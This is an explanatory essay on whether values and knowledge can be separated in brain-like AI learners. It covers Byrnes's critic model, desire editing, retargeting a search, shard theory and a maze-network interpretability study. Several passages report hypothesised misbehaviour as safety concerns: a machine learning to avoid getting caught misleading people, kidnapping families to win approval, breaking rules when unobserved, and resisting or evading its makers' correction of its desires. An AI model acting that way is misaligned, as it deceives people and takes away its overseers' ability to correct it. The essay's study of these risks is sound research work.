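# Whether value and knowledge can be separated in brain-like learners

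## What it would mean to freeze values and let knowledge grow

A brain-like learner is a still-hypothetical machine that would learn roughly as an animal's brain does. It would build a picture of its surroundings from experience, receive signals that mark some events as good and others as bad, and keep adjusting itself for as long as it ran. Some researchers who study the safety of such machines ask whether their values and knowledge could be separated, so that a designer could keep the values fixed while the knowledge grew. The question is partly about engineering and partly about brains, since brains are the only working examples available to study.

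A machine that never stops learning may change what it pursues as well as what it believes. If it does, the tests its makers ran last month may no longer be a reliable guide to its behavior. Stephanie Chan says in her talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) that many current methods for evaluating and aligning AI models assume a single, unchanging base model. People disagree about how soon this will matter. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning in language models a "huge huge problem" that would last for years, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said it looked less difficult than it seemed.

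Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like machines, discusses freezing desires in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. In his view, such a machine runs two learning processes at once. One learns about the world, as when somebody tells you that the capital of Uganda is Kampala and your beliefs change but your desires don't. The other changes desires, as when you try a new activity, enjoy it, and want to do it again. Byrnes rules out switching off the learning about the world, because the machine needs it to get anything important done. He finds it less crazy to switch off the learning of desires, at least in some situations. Freezing a component here means setting its learning rate, the number that scales every adjustment, to zero while the machine keeps using the component.

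One reason to freeze a machine's desires is that the reward signal a programmer writes will contain errors, and the longer the desires adapt to the signal, the more closely they fit the errors too. Byrnes gives the example of a machine that is rewarded for human approval and kidnaps people's families to get it. Freezing the desires early might preserve the ones the machine's makers intended, if it has them by then, but Byrnes doubts that it always would. He expects a machine to learn to avoid getting caught misleading people before it learns to avoid misleading them, because people get annoyed right after they catch it.

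Freezing values might also reduce ability, because a learner can plan without new desires but needs them to form habits and shortcuts. Byrnes thinks a designer could address this by letting new desires form but keeping them too weak to override the important ones. He considers a single global stop on new desires too crude.

### Reward, value and the other parts of a learner

The word "values" has more than one meaning here. A woman new to town is walking to work hungry when she finds a bakery, buys a warm roll and eats it. The taste is a *reward*, a signal, innate in animals and programmed in machines, that marks an event as good or bad when it happens. A few mornings later, her mood lifts at the street corner, before she has tasted anything. The lift reflects *value*, a learner's estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation, thought or action. The *critic*, also called the value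 function, is the learned part that outputs this estimate.

She also learns that the shop is past the chemist's and closes on Mondays. These facts belong to her *world model*, the learned part of her that predicts what is true and what will happen. "Knowledge" means the content of this model. After some weeks, she turns left at the corner while thinking about something else. This habit is a *policy*, a learned tendency to act a certain way in a given situation, and the part of her that holds it is the *actor*.

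Holding the reward fixed would not keep her wants from changing. She liked warm bread before she moved, but this particular corner did not attract her then. In *new version of intro to brain like agi safety*, Byrnes places the brain's innate rewards mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, two evolutionarily old structures beneath the cortex. He argues that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from these rewards. If he is right, a fairly constant set of rewards can produce wants that keep changing for a lifetime, and a designer who hopes to keep the wants constant has to freeze the critic.

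Critics commonly learn by the temporal-difference rule. After each step, the learner compares its earlier estimate with the reward it has just received plus its estimate for the situation it has now reached:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $s$ is the situation the learner has left, $s'$ is the one it has reached, $r$ is the reward received on the way, and $V$ is the critic's estimate. The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. $\delta$ is the *prediction error*, and the critic's weights (its adjustable numbers) change in proportion to it.

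Let the roll be worth 10 and the discount be 0.9, and let each estimate start at zero and move by half its error. On the first morning nothing changes at the corner, but at the shop door the roll produces an error of 10, and $V(\text{door})$ rises to 5. On the second morning the step from corner to door brings no reward but leads to a place with an estimate of 5, so the error is $0.9 \times 5 - 0 = 4.5$ and $V(\text{corner})$ rises to 2.25. After enough mornings the door settles at 10 and the corner at 9, and the errors vanish. If the rolls then turn stale, the errors become negative and both estimates fall, whereas in a frozen critic they would stay at 10 and 9.

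In many designs, the error $\delta$ that trains the critic also trains the actor. If the critic were frozen but the actor kept learning from $\delta$, reward could still change behaviour, because $r$ is part of the error. Freezing the critic fixes the value estimates, but it fixes behaviour only to the extent that behaviour depends on them.

### The critic as a readout of knowledge

A table with one entry per place is enough for a single street. It fails for a learner that hardly ever meets exactly the same situation twice. Such a learner needs *features*, also called latent variables: internal variables of the world model that stand for something, such as "the shop is open" or "a person is crying". In its simplest form the critic is then a *readout*, a learned set of weights that turns features into an output:

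$$V(s) = w \cdot \phi(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + w_2\phi_2(s) + \dots$$

The temporal-difference rule becomes $\Delta w = \alpha\,\delta\,\phi(s)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The error changes a feature's weight only when that feature is active. Setting $\alpha$ to zero freezes $w$.

Suppose the woman's critic has a weight of 4 for being near the bakery, 6 for the bakery being open, and −3 for rain. At the door on a dry day when the bakery is open, $V$ is 10. One morning a neighbour tells her that the baker has retired. The feature for "open" goes from 1 to 0, and $V$ drops to 4 although no weight has changed. This is most of what an advocate of freezing hopes for, since her choices change with the facts while an open bakery is still worth 6. The remaining 4 is a drawback of freezing. An unfrozen critic would get negative errors at the closed door, which would lower the weight for being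 near the bakery until the place no longer attracted her.

The formula also poses the whole problem. A designer can freeze $w$, but $\phi$ belongs to the world model, which has to keep learning. If both change, the estimate for a given situation changes by

$$\Delta V = \Delta w \cdot \phi + w \cdot \Delta\phi + \Delta w \cdot \Delta\phi$$

Setting the learning rate on $w$ to zero removes the two terms that contain $\Delta w$ and leaves $w \cdot \Delta\phi$. That term includes both the news about the baker, which should change the estimate, and changes in what a feature represents. A critic with many layers is harder to write down, but it has the same problem if its inputs come from a world model that is still learning.

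### Four senses of "separate"

Value and knowledge are separate *in place* when different tissues or program modules carry them. Evidence from brain scans and brain injuries is most directly relevant to this kind of separation.

Value and knowledge are separate *in code* when different directions in the activity of the same cells carry them. For example, the sum of two neurons' firing rates might track how good an option is, while the difference between the rates tracks which option it is. Rates of 8 and 2 give a sum of 10 and a difference of 6. Both cells contribute to both quantities, so removing cells could not eliminate one quantity and spare the other. But one downstream cell could add the rates to recover how good the option is, and another could subtract them to recover which option it is.

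Separation *in learning* means value and knowledge each have their own adjustable weights and teaching signal. Engineers already build machines this way. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) gives an algorithm in which the world model, the actor and the critic each have their own parameters and measure of error to reduce. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) describes DreamerV2, a program that learned to play video games. Its critic takes the world model's internal states as input, but the corrections that train the critic do not alter those states. The agent in *Multimodal Dreaming* (2025) blocks corrections in both directions.

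Some influence remains. These critics train on sequences that the world model generates, so a change in the world model changes what the critic learns. In *Multimodal Dreaming*, the current policy also gathers the experience used to train the world model, so what the agent pursues affects what it learns about the world.

Value and knowledge are separate *in effect* when one can change without changing what the other contributes to choice. Value contributes the worth of a given state of affairs. An open bakery, for example, is worth 6 to the woman, whatever else she has learned in the meantime. The psychologist Saul Sternberg uses a closely related test in *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules* (2003). He counts two parts of a process as modules if and only if each can change independently of the other. To show this, an experimenter needs one manipulation that changes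 only the first part and another that changes only the second.

Sternberg gives the example of a 1992 experiment by Osman and colleagues, in which people used a character's position to choose which hand to respond with, and its category, letter or digit, to decide whether to respond at all. An awkward pairing of positions with hands delayed the choice of hand by about 121 milliseconds and the decision to respond by about 3. Making letters and digits harder to tell apart delayed the decision by 43 milliseconds and the choice of hand by 2.5. Both measurements came from electrical activity over the motor cortex, so the experiment gave evidence of two processes that can be changed separately, but it did not show that they happen in different places. Sternberg warns against treating the small effects as zero, because the experiment had only six participants and the 2.5-millisecond effect could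 really have been as large as 15 milliseconds.

Value and knowledge are harder to measure separately, because an observer usually sees only a choice, which depends on both. Sternberg (1999) calls this a composite measure, and an experimenter who relies on one usually has to test a rule for how its parts combine. In $V = w \cdot \phi$, the two parts are multiplied, so halving the woman's weight on an open bakery would change $V$ exactly as much as halving her estimate of the chance that it is open. Someone who only watched her walk past could not tell whether she had stopped liking bread or had heard about the baker.

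To freeze values while knowledge grows, a learner must be able to update its knowledge without changing the weights that store its values or the effect of those weights on behaviour. If one weight stores both a fact and a liking, a learning rate of zero stops the fact from updating, and any other rate lets the liking drift. If values have their own weights but the meaning of those weights depends on features that the world model keeps revising, behaviour can change even when the value weights are fixed.

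Values can be frozen even if they are stored in the same place as knowledge. A programmer can freeze any set of weights by listing them, wherever they are in memory, and two sets of synapses in the same patch of brain could in principle respond to different teaching signals. Separation in the neural code would help a researcher find the value signal, but it would not be enough to keep that signal fixed, because in the two-neuron example a change in either cell's firing shifts both the sum and the difference.

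### The brain regions involved

A few parts of the brain come up again and again in the evidence:

- The **cortex** is the folded outer sheet of the brain, and much of an animal's world model probably resides there.
- The **orbitofrontal cortex** is the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes, long proposed as the place where the brain represents value.
- The **striatum** lies beneath the cortex and receives input from many of its areas; one hypothesis puts a critic in its lower part and an actor in its upper part.
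- The **amygdala**, a cluster of cells deep in the temporal lobe, helps to link sights, sounds and smells with threat or reward.
- The **hippocampus** supports memory and navigation, and seems to take part in imagining possible courses of action.
- **Dopamine neurons** in the midbrain fire in brief bursts that resemble the prediction error $\delta$, and their branches reach the striatum and many other areas.

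In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes assigns the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and amygdala to a "Learning Subsystem" that makes up more than 90% of the brain and learns its content from scratch. He draws the brain's main boundary between innate reward and everything learned. Value and knowledge are both learned in his account, so this boundary cannot settle whether they are separate.

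### Four views

Byrnes thinks the brain has a learned critic separate from its world model, and he expects brain-like machines to have one too. According to Byrnes, John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, expects a machine's beliefs and desires to be part of one large learned structure. A third view is that the brain stores no values, only tendencies to act that reward has strengthened or weakened. The last is that the brain computes value when it needs it, by combining predictions of what will follow with weights for how rewarding each outcome is. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats these predictions and weights as two components for a machine to learn.

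## The view that the brain has a separate learned critic

Byrnes's case for a separate critic starts with the question of how innate drives can respond to learned concepts. Evolution could build a circuit that reacts to sugar on the tongue or to a slithering snake, but not one that reacts to a plan to phone the bakery, because each brain learns its own concepts and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent them. Yet thinking about a concept can make people salivate, blush or cry. Byrnes proposes that a set of learned predictors, which he calls *thought assessors*, connects the learned concepts to the innate circuits. One of these predictors is the critic.

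### How a thought gets its score

Byrnes roughly equates the cortex with what he calls the thought generator. A thought in his sense can be a memory, a plan, a tune or a command to stand up. The senses and the world model restrict what a person can think. Someone sitting at a desk in Boston can imagine scuba-diving off Madagascar, but she can't think that she is doing it right now. Within those limits, reinforcement learning guides which thought the cortex produces.

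Byrnes argues that the cortex can't hold two plans at once, because the plans would need different activity patterns in the same cells. Someone deciding between the gym and the café compares them by thinking of one and then the other. Hippocampal recordings by Johnson and Redish in 2007 suggest that rats at a fork in a maze also imagine the two routes one after the other.

Each thought assessor takes the current thought as input and predicts one innate signal, such as a sweet taste, tears or goosebumps. Byrnes places the assessors mainly in the striatum and nearby structures and guesses that there are hundreds or thousands of them. Together their predictions form a scorecard with standard entries, which hardwired circuits can use whatever the thought is about. The critic is the assessor that estimates *valence*, the brain's running judgement of whether the current thought is good or bad.

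The scorecard goes to the hypothalamus and brainstem, where innate circuits set the actual valence. Sometimes they use the critic's guess, which Byrnes calls "defer-to-predictor mode". At other times they override it, using the other entries on the scorecard or their own information about pain, hunger and taste. Suppose a nauseous woman picks up the phone to order a cake for next week. Her critic may score the plan well, but another assessor predicts eating, and her innate circuits combine that prediction with the nausea and lower the valence. Byrnes uses the same mechanism to explain the Dead Sea salt experiment, in which salt-deprived rats suddenly sought out a cue for a taste they had disliked.

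If the valence is high, the thought persists, can control the muscles and leads to further thoughts. If it is very negative, the cortex drops the thought and produces another.

The valence also trains the critic. Let $\hat v(t)$ be the critic's guess at time $t$ and $v(t)$ the actual valence. The critic learns to forecast the valence a fraction of a second ahead, $\Delta$, so its error is

$$\text{error} = v(t+\Delta) - \hat v(t)$$

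When the innate circuits defer, $v$ equals $\hat v$, and the error is the difference between the critic's later guess and its earlier one. The earlier guess then moves towards the later one, much as the estimate for the street corner moved towards the estimate for the bakery door under the temporal-difference rule. When the innate circuits override the guess, they set $v$, and the critic receives new information about reward.

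Byrnes illustrates this with his first slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cream cake. As he raised the fork, his assessors forecast something mildly pleasant. His brainstem then reacted far more strongly to the taste, and the error corrected the assessors. Afterwards, any thought that included eating this cake had a higher valence. A daydream about the cake scored a little, a workable plan to get some scored more, and a decision to carry out the plan scored more still. His thoughts therefore tended to move from daydreaming towards ordering a cake. Byrnes admits that he has no rigorous model of this last step, although a critic must guide planning somehow to be useful.

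### What is separate and what is shared

Byrnes's example of kittens shivering in cold rain shows how closely the critic and the world model are connected. The features that represent this scene help a person recognize it in a picture and predict what will happen to the kittens. The assessor for crying receives the same features as input and has learned that tears tend to follow when those features are active, so a person can bring on tears by imagining the kittens.

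In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes says he expects beliefs and desires in a brain-like machine to be "two separate (but interconnected) inscrutable learned data structures", whereas Wentworth expects one. In the formula $V = w \cdot \phi$, the world model produces the features $\phi$ and the critic stores the weights $w$. Similarly, the learned link from features to tears belongs to the assessor, while the features themselves belong to the world model. Byrnes concedes that the assessors can use anything in the world model as input, but he claims that the two structures have their own adjustable contents and learn from different signals.

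One argument for expecting knowledge and value to have different teaching signals is that the world shows an animal whether its predictions about the senses were right, but not whether it should be looking for food or for a mate, at least not within its lifetime. Innate circuits therefore have to supply a teaching signal based on what helped its ancestors. Byrnes makes a related argument about machines in *new version of intro to brain like agi safety*. If a programmer set the reward of MuZero, a program that learns to play games, to zero forever, it would keep making random moves and never start to fight for justice.

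Byrnes describes two learning algorithms, one that updates beliefs and one that updates desires. Updating beliefs can change a decision without changing desires. For example, someone who wants to see Uganda's capital knows which flight to book after learning that it is Kampala. The algorithm that updates desires can remove them as well as add them. Someone with depression may stop enjoying an old hobby and then stop wanting to do it. Byrnes also distinguishes desires from behavior. He wants to visit Paris but has never been there, so his past trips would not reveal the desire.

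The separation is less complete than the phrase "two learning algorithms" suggests. Byrnes's thought generator combines the world model with the actor, so the cortex learns both to predict the senses and to produce thoughts with high valence. Desires also affect what a person learns about. For example, someone who likes birds will read about them. The actor's role matters more to a designer, because if she froze only the critic, valence could still train the actor and so change which thoughts came up. She would have to restrict that training as well.

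### How well the evidence supports the model

Byrnes presents his model as what he currently believes and does not claim that neuroscientists agree on it. Adam Marblestone, who proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialized training signals, finds it promising. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he, like Byrnes, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem that trains it. He imagines feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires, although his hypothalamus and brainstem have no concept of a scientist. A thought assessor could connect the situation to shame by learning which concepts tend to come before the innate reaction.

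Laughter is one of the best-developed examples. Byrnes thinks that circuits in the hypothalamus trigger laughter when an animal detects mild signs of danger but is basically safe, as in play-fighting. Researchers have found laughter circuits in tickled rats. A baby laughs at tickling or peekaboo, and a laughter assessor could then learn to predict the same reaction to more abstract mixtures of threat and safety. This could explain why adults laugh at jokes and when they are nervous.

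Marblestone cites several findings in support of the model. Fei Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Marblestone would expect this if evolution had produced detailed innate circuits in those areas and a fairly generic learning system elsewhere. In the fruit fly, about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, a center for associative learning. He takes this as a sign that brains have long been able to train many assessors in parallel.

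The cell counts mainly support the division between innate and learned parts of the brain, but don't show that the critic is separate from the world model, since both are learned. The fly evidence is more relevant because it suggests that different signals teach different learned parts. But those parts could all be assessors, so the finding may reveal little about how assessors relate to a world model. Asterisk describes Byrnes's theory as "far from validated in its details", and Marblestone thinks a proper test might require very large brain-mapping projects.

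Some parts of the model have much broader support than others:

- Many neuroscientists accept that some dopamine neurons respond much like a reward prediction error. Researchers have also found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, parenting and other social behavior.
- Scientists disagree about whether the cortex learns its content from scratch. Byrnes counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly and the brain theorist Jeff Hawkins as likely supporters of most or all of his hypothesis. He expects Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and others who believe in innate mental modules to reject it.
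- The large set of assessors, its location mainly in the striatum, and the switching between deferring and overriding are Byrnes's hypotheses.

The argument for thought assessors is weaker if evolution built some concepts into the cortex, which is disputed. Innate circuits could then connect to those concepts directly, and the brain would have less need for a learned link.

### Editing the critic

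If a machine stores its desires in a separate structure, a programmer might be able to write a desire into it. Byrnes proposed a plan of this kind in 2023. He illustrates it by asking readers to imagine that the person they most admire calls the moon the best thing there is, and that they come to feel the same way. Moon posters and moon missions would then appeal to them, and a villain's plot to blow up the moon would upset them. Byrnes thinks this could happen because the valence of a thought is roughly a weighted combination of the valences of its parts. Changing the weight on one concept would affect every thought that contained it.

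His plan applies the same idea to the concept of human flourishing. The programmers would first let the machine learn the concept from human language. To find it, they might show the machine videos and record which features become active when a character says "human flourishing". Those features could represent someone saying the words rather than the concept itself, so the programmers would need to study when else they are active and what they connect to. They would then give the concept a very high weight in the critic, perhaps set all the other weights to zero, and stop or limit further changes to the machine's desires.

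If the other weights are set to zero, useful steps have no value by themselves. Suppose the weight on human flourishing is 100 and the weight on recharging the battery is 0. The thought of recharging then scores well only if the machine also thinks about how a charged battery would help people to flourish. If the concept of flourishing is active at a strength of 0.2, for instance, the thought scores 20. Byrnes says an all-knowing planner could manage this way but a real machine probably could not. He would therefore let useful steps acquire some valence of their own, ideally less than the goal they serve. A means might still end up with more valence than the goal, because the machine's code would make no basic distinction between the two. In the version he described in 2025, the programmers also prevent the original desire from fading and keep all others weaker.

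Seth Herd's *Human preferences as RL critic values* suggests a quicker way to locate the concept. The programmers would ask the machine to think about human flourishing, or another goal they chose, and then increase the weights from all the active concepts into the critic. This avoids searching through the machine's features, but it would also strengthen the weights from anything else the machine was thinking about. Both proposals require the machine to understand the concept before it is able and willing to resist the edit.

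Byrnes doesn't expect the edited machine to trick itself into believing that people are flourishing. A plan to deceive itself would be a thought like any other, and its current critic would give that thought a low score. One reader objected that people deceive themselves in similar ways all the time, and that a person's present values can keep them from seeing what is wrong with those values. In the discussion that followed, Byrnes gave the example of a child who loves sweets, eats too many and feels sick. The child's brainstem sends a negative reward, and the desire for sweets weakens. His plan deliberately removes most of this kind of correction, which protects a good desire from drifting but also leaves the machine without one of the ways people get over bad desires.

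In 2023 Byrnes called the plan mediocre and said he didn't know whether it would lead to a good future. He has since become more pessimistic. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he says he dislikes how the plan clashes with continual learning and with concepts that change as the machine learns. It also unnerves him that the machine's motivation would be unlike that of any agent that has ever existed. His revised introduction adds that the machine's makers might have to keep pausing it to examine its changing world model and desires, while a less careful competitor let its own machine run at full speed.

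### Pausing some updates and not others

Stopping all desire updates at once would resemble early stopping in machine learning, where a programmer ends training after a model has learned the general pattern but before it starts to fit the noise in the data. This works if the model learns the right thing first. Byrnes doubts that a machine would, because the intended desires may be no simpler than the unintended ones. For example, a desire not to mislead people and a desire not to get caught misleading them both require the machine to model what people believe. If it first learns to avoid getting caught, as he expects, stopping early would not help.

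In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes is more interested in pauses in learning that apply only to certain updates or situations. People sometimes arrange such pauses for themselves. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, so his brain has never learned to crave them. A machine could likewise avoid experiences that might change its desires. Its makers would welcome this if they liked its present desires, but it would prevent them from correcting desires they disliked.

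He thinks human compassion may rely on another kind of selective pause. In his thought experiment, an all-powerful being called Omega offers him a button. Pressing it will protect 100,000 people from HIV, but will put a speck of dust in the eye of an alien too distant to ever affect him. He presses it. The offers get worse each day, and on the tenth day he could get his spouse a small bubble tea by vaporizing a planet of billions of happy aliens. He refuses, although nobody would ever find out.

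If the reward of a machine in a lab depends only on what people can observe, then every time it breaks a rule without getting caught, it learns that breaking rules is rewarded. Over time it could become willing to do much worse things. Byrnes says he would not change this way because he finds the thought of the aliens' suffering unpleasant in itself.

The difficulty is to explain how an innate reaction to other people could extend to aliens that he has never seen. Byrnes suggests the following mechanism:

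1. Innate detectors in the brainstem respond to faces, voices and certain kinds of touch.
2. While these detectors signal that a person is present, a learned model updates. It finds out which features of the world model go with the presence of another person.
3. When nobody is present, the model's learning rate falls to zero, but the model continues to read the person's thoughts.
4. If a thought contains the features it has learned, the model can trigger the social reaction without anyone being there.

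If the model kept learning while nobody was present, it could learn that thoughts of absent people are false alarms, and compassion for them would fade. Pausing the learning prevents this. Byrnes calls his account oversimplified, and his evidence for it is mostly that it would explain familiar feelings.

A reader of the post questioned how much of morality comes from such instincts, arguing that almost nobody objected to slavery before the eighteenth century, even though many people saw slaves suffer every day. On this view, people learn much of their morality from culture and reasoning, and these lessons gradually pass from the world model into the value function. The historical claim is sweeping, but the objection is serious for anyone who wants to pause updates. People can change their moral views by reading or thinking alone, and a rule that allowed updates only around other people might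 block some of those changes.

Songbirds are a more direct example of a brain that restricts its own learning. Asterisk reports that a young bird's dopamine neurons respond to whether a note it sings is closer to or further from its tutor's song. These error signals are strong when the bird practices alone, but the same circuits suppress them when it sings to a mate, and the learned song stays the same. This shows that a brain can switch off learning in one situation while still using what it has learned. However, the bird is keeping a skill fixed, so the example doesn't show that a brain can do the same with a critic.

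A learned prediction can also stay wrong when the innate circuits defer to it. Byrnes thinks the fear of spiders can maintain itself this way. The thought of a spider causes alarm, and the alarm appears to confirm the prediction. Someone may encounter thousands of harmless garden spiders without losing the fear, and may need carefully designed exposure therapy to overcome it.

### Where Byrnes's view stands in 2026

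Byrnes's 2026 posts keep the separate critic but concentrate on the reward function. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he imagines that researchers have built a powerful brain-like machine that is indifferent to human welfare and ask him what reward function to give it. He considers this choice by far the most important place to intervene. He does not discuss editing desires directly, an approach he says he is currently much more pessimistic about. In July 2026 he also published *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (RL is reinforcement learning).

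He explains this emphasis in his revised introduction. He expects that a machine that keeps learning in the real world will settle into whatever patterns of thought and behavior suit its reward function and surroundings, so its initial training environment would have little lasting effect. A designer who lets the machine's desires keep updating therefore needs a reward function that still works long after initial training.

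Byrnes hopes to base that function on two human drives. One makes other people's pleasure and suffering matter to the agent, and the other makes it care about approval and take pride in its own conduct. He is unsure whether the second drive would keep working in a machine with far more power than the people around it, and he presents his doubts as a dialogue. A pessimist argues that people stay decent partly because they regularly meet others who might catch and shame them. An optimist replies that researchers might find the mechanism behind this need for contact and adjust it. Byrnes concludes that a much more powerful agent could still behave well, but only in a certain kind of setup.

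## The view that value and knowledge are one learned structure

Byrnes expects programmers to write the division between beliefs and desires into a machine's source code. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes Wentworth as expecting any such division to emerge during training, inside a single learned structure. If Wentworth is right, a programmer can't simply list the value weights and freeze them.

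Two other bodies of work make the distinction between value and knowledge less clear. Active inference, a theory of the brain, treats wanting as a kind of expecting. A theorem in decision theory shows that the same preferences can usually fit more than one combination of beliefs and desires.

### Retargeting a search

Wentworth nevertheless thinks a designer might be able to choose what such a machine pursues. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, calls his plan "Just Retarget the Search". It relies on two assumptions. One is the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the idea that different learners arrive at many of the same concepts, so the machine would have a concept close to the one its makers have in mind. The other is that training produces a general search process inside the machine, which takes a goal as input and looks for ways to reach it. With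 good enough tools for reading the machine's internals, the designer would:

1. find the internal concept that corresponds to the intended goal;
2. find the search process;
3. rewire the search, or set its input, so that it works towards that concept.

Byrnes's plan for editing the critic is similar, but his programmers know where the critic is because they wrote it. Wentworth's programmers would have to find the goal input among the learned weights.

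The search algorithm A* shows how a goal can be separate from the knowledge used to reach it. To find a route through a maze, A* gives each square $n$ a score:

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

Here $g$ is the number of steps taken to reach the square and $h$ is a guess at the distance still to go. The algorithm keeps extending the route from the square with the lowest score. A common guess is the straight-line distance to the target, which ignores the walls. Suppose a square took 5 steps to reach and the target is 6 squares across and 8 up from it. Then $h$ is 10 and the score is 15. If someone moves the target to 3 across and 4 up, $h$ falls to 5 and the score to 10. Only the target's coordinates change, while the map and the rule for guessing stay the same. In the discussion below his post, Wentworth used straight-line distance to argue that many useful shortcuts depend on the environment and not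 on the goal.

Several readers doubted that this holds for more capable systems. One gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialized rules for judging whether a move will help it win. If its goal were instead to keep as many pawns as possible, neither those rules nor its table of solved endgames would help. "This position is nearly won" is both a fact about chess and an estimate of value for a player who wants to win. Much of what such a program has learned about the game is therefore useful only for its original goal, and replacing that goal could leave it a much weaker player.

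Another reader argued that a system can consider only a tiny fraction of the possible plans, so most of its work is deciding which ones to consider. If goals have shaped that process too, changing how the system chooses among those plans may have little effect. Wentworth replied that a general search would call itself repeatedly to solve smaller problems, and that a designer needs to change only the outermost call. The reader accepted that a machine could work this way and saw no strong reason for retargeting to fail if it did. But he expected real systems to be tuned to the tasks they were trained on, with search playing a smaller part.

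The two also disagreed about whether anyone could retarget an adult's search, even with the ability to read and edit the whole brain. The reader doubted it, while Wentworth thought it was possible. His example was a man whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. People can work out how to do almost any task they are given, so he thinks they must have a search process that accepts new targets. He added that someone with a single hardwired target would be quite unlike a normal human, since most people seem to rely on stored answers most of the time. His example shows that people can take on new tasks, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could replace their underlying desires, because a man who finds housing because it is his job may have the same desires as before.

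Researchers have found something like search inside at least one trained network. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* examines a network that learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Some of the network's channels, which are grids of numbers laid out like the board, represent the direction in which a box at each location will be pushed. The connections between these channels encode how each push changes a box's position, so they contain part of a world model. The network builds plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares. When a plan runs into an obstacle, the network erases the last few steps, and an alternative can form. The marked squares work much like the target in the A* search algorithm, so moving them should change the plan. It is less clear whether anyone could replace the aim of putting boxes on squares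 with a different one, such as keeping boxes apart.

Wentworth thinks a designer would probably have to build the goal out of the machine's internal concepts, because the machine might not have a ready-made concept for it. He guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express this way than "human values". He says retargeting the search is not robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where aiming at slightly the wrong target could be disastrous. He also expects that designers would have to retarget regularly during training. A brain-like learner never finishes training, so its designers might have to keep doing this for as long as it ran.

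### Values as many small circuits

Shard theory gives a designer less reason to expect a single target. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it in 2022 to explain how people come to value things. *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* retells their example of a baby who enjoys juice. The baby learns to grab a juice pouch within reach, then to move around to find one, and then to model where one might be. Reward strengthens the circuits that led to the juice, so they are more likely to activate in similar situations.

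In *Shard Theory*, Pope and Turner call such circuits *shards* and define them as "contextually activated, behavior-steering computations" in brains and artificial networks. A juice shard might become active when the baby is thirsty or sees a pouch, and then favor plans that the baby's world model predicts will lead to juice. If another shard favors staying near a parent, the baby's behavior depends on how strongly each is active. On this view, a person's values are a large collection of such influences.

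A programmer who wanted to freeze the baby's liking for juice would have trouble deciding what to freeze. The circuit that responds to the pouch has to recognize the pouch, and the circuit that looks for juice has to use what the baby knows about the kitchen. If she froze both circuits completely, the baby might not learn that the juice had moved to another cupboard. If she froze only the connections that give plans for getting juice their influence, she would be assuming that training had separated those connections from the rest, which it may not have done.

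Shard theory still allows for a separate critic. Some signal has to strengthen the circuits that lead to reward, and a critic could help provide it. Shard theory differs from Byrnes's view mainly on where to find an adult's values after that learning.

### A maze-solving network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues (2023) looked for goals inside a network that another group had trained to move through mazes to a piece of cheese. The network had 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across a whole image. At each step it received a picture of the maze and could move in one of four directions or stay put. Reaching the cheese brought a reward of 10 and ended the episode. The network trained on 100,000 mazes for 200 million steps, and the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5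 squares at the top right.

The training method, PPO, normally uses a critic to help decide how to adjust the policy. But the trained policy chooses its moves without using the critic, so any goals that guide those moves must be in the policy network itself.

When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a fork, the researchers predicted whether the network would reach the cheese. They used the straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner and to the fork, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after they allowed for the number of steps. They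 concluded that seeing cheese nearby makes the network more likely to pursue it, much as shard theory would predict.

They then looked at a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. They picked out by eye 11 channels whose activity followed the location of the cheese. To test whether these channels affected behavior, they replaced the channels' values with ones recorded in another maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence behavior mostly through the cheese's location, but they also carry some other information.

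Setting a single value in channel 55 to +5.5 often made the network go to the matching part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. The researchers then removed the cheese and made the edit for every square in turn. They measured success by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves that led straight to the square. Three moves with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, for example, would score the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 for edits to channel 55 and 0.695 for edits to all 11 channels. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found. Squares far from the path to the top-right corner were harder to target.

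In a second method, the researchers recorded the layer's activity with and without cheese in the maze and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting it made the network much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner drew the network towards the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the network away. If each vector simply measured how strongly the network pursued something, both adding and subtracting should have worked.

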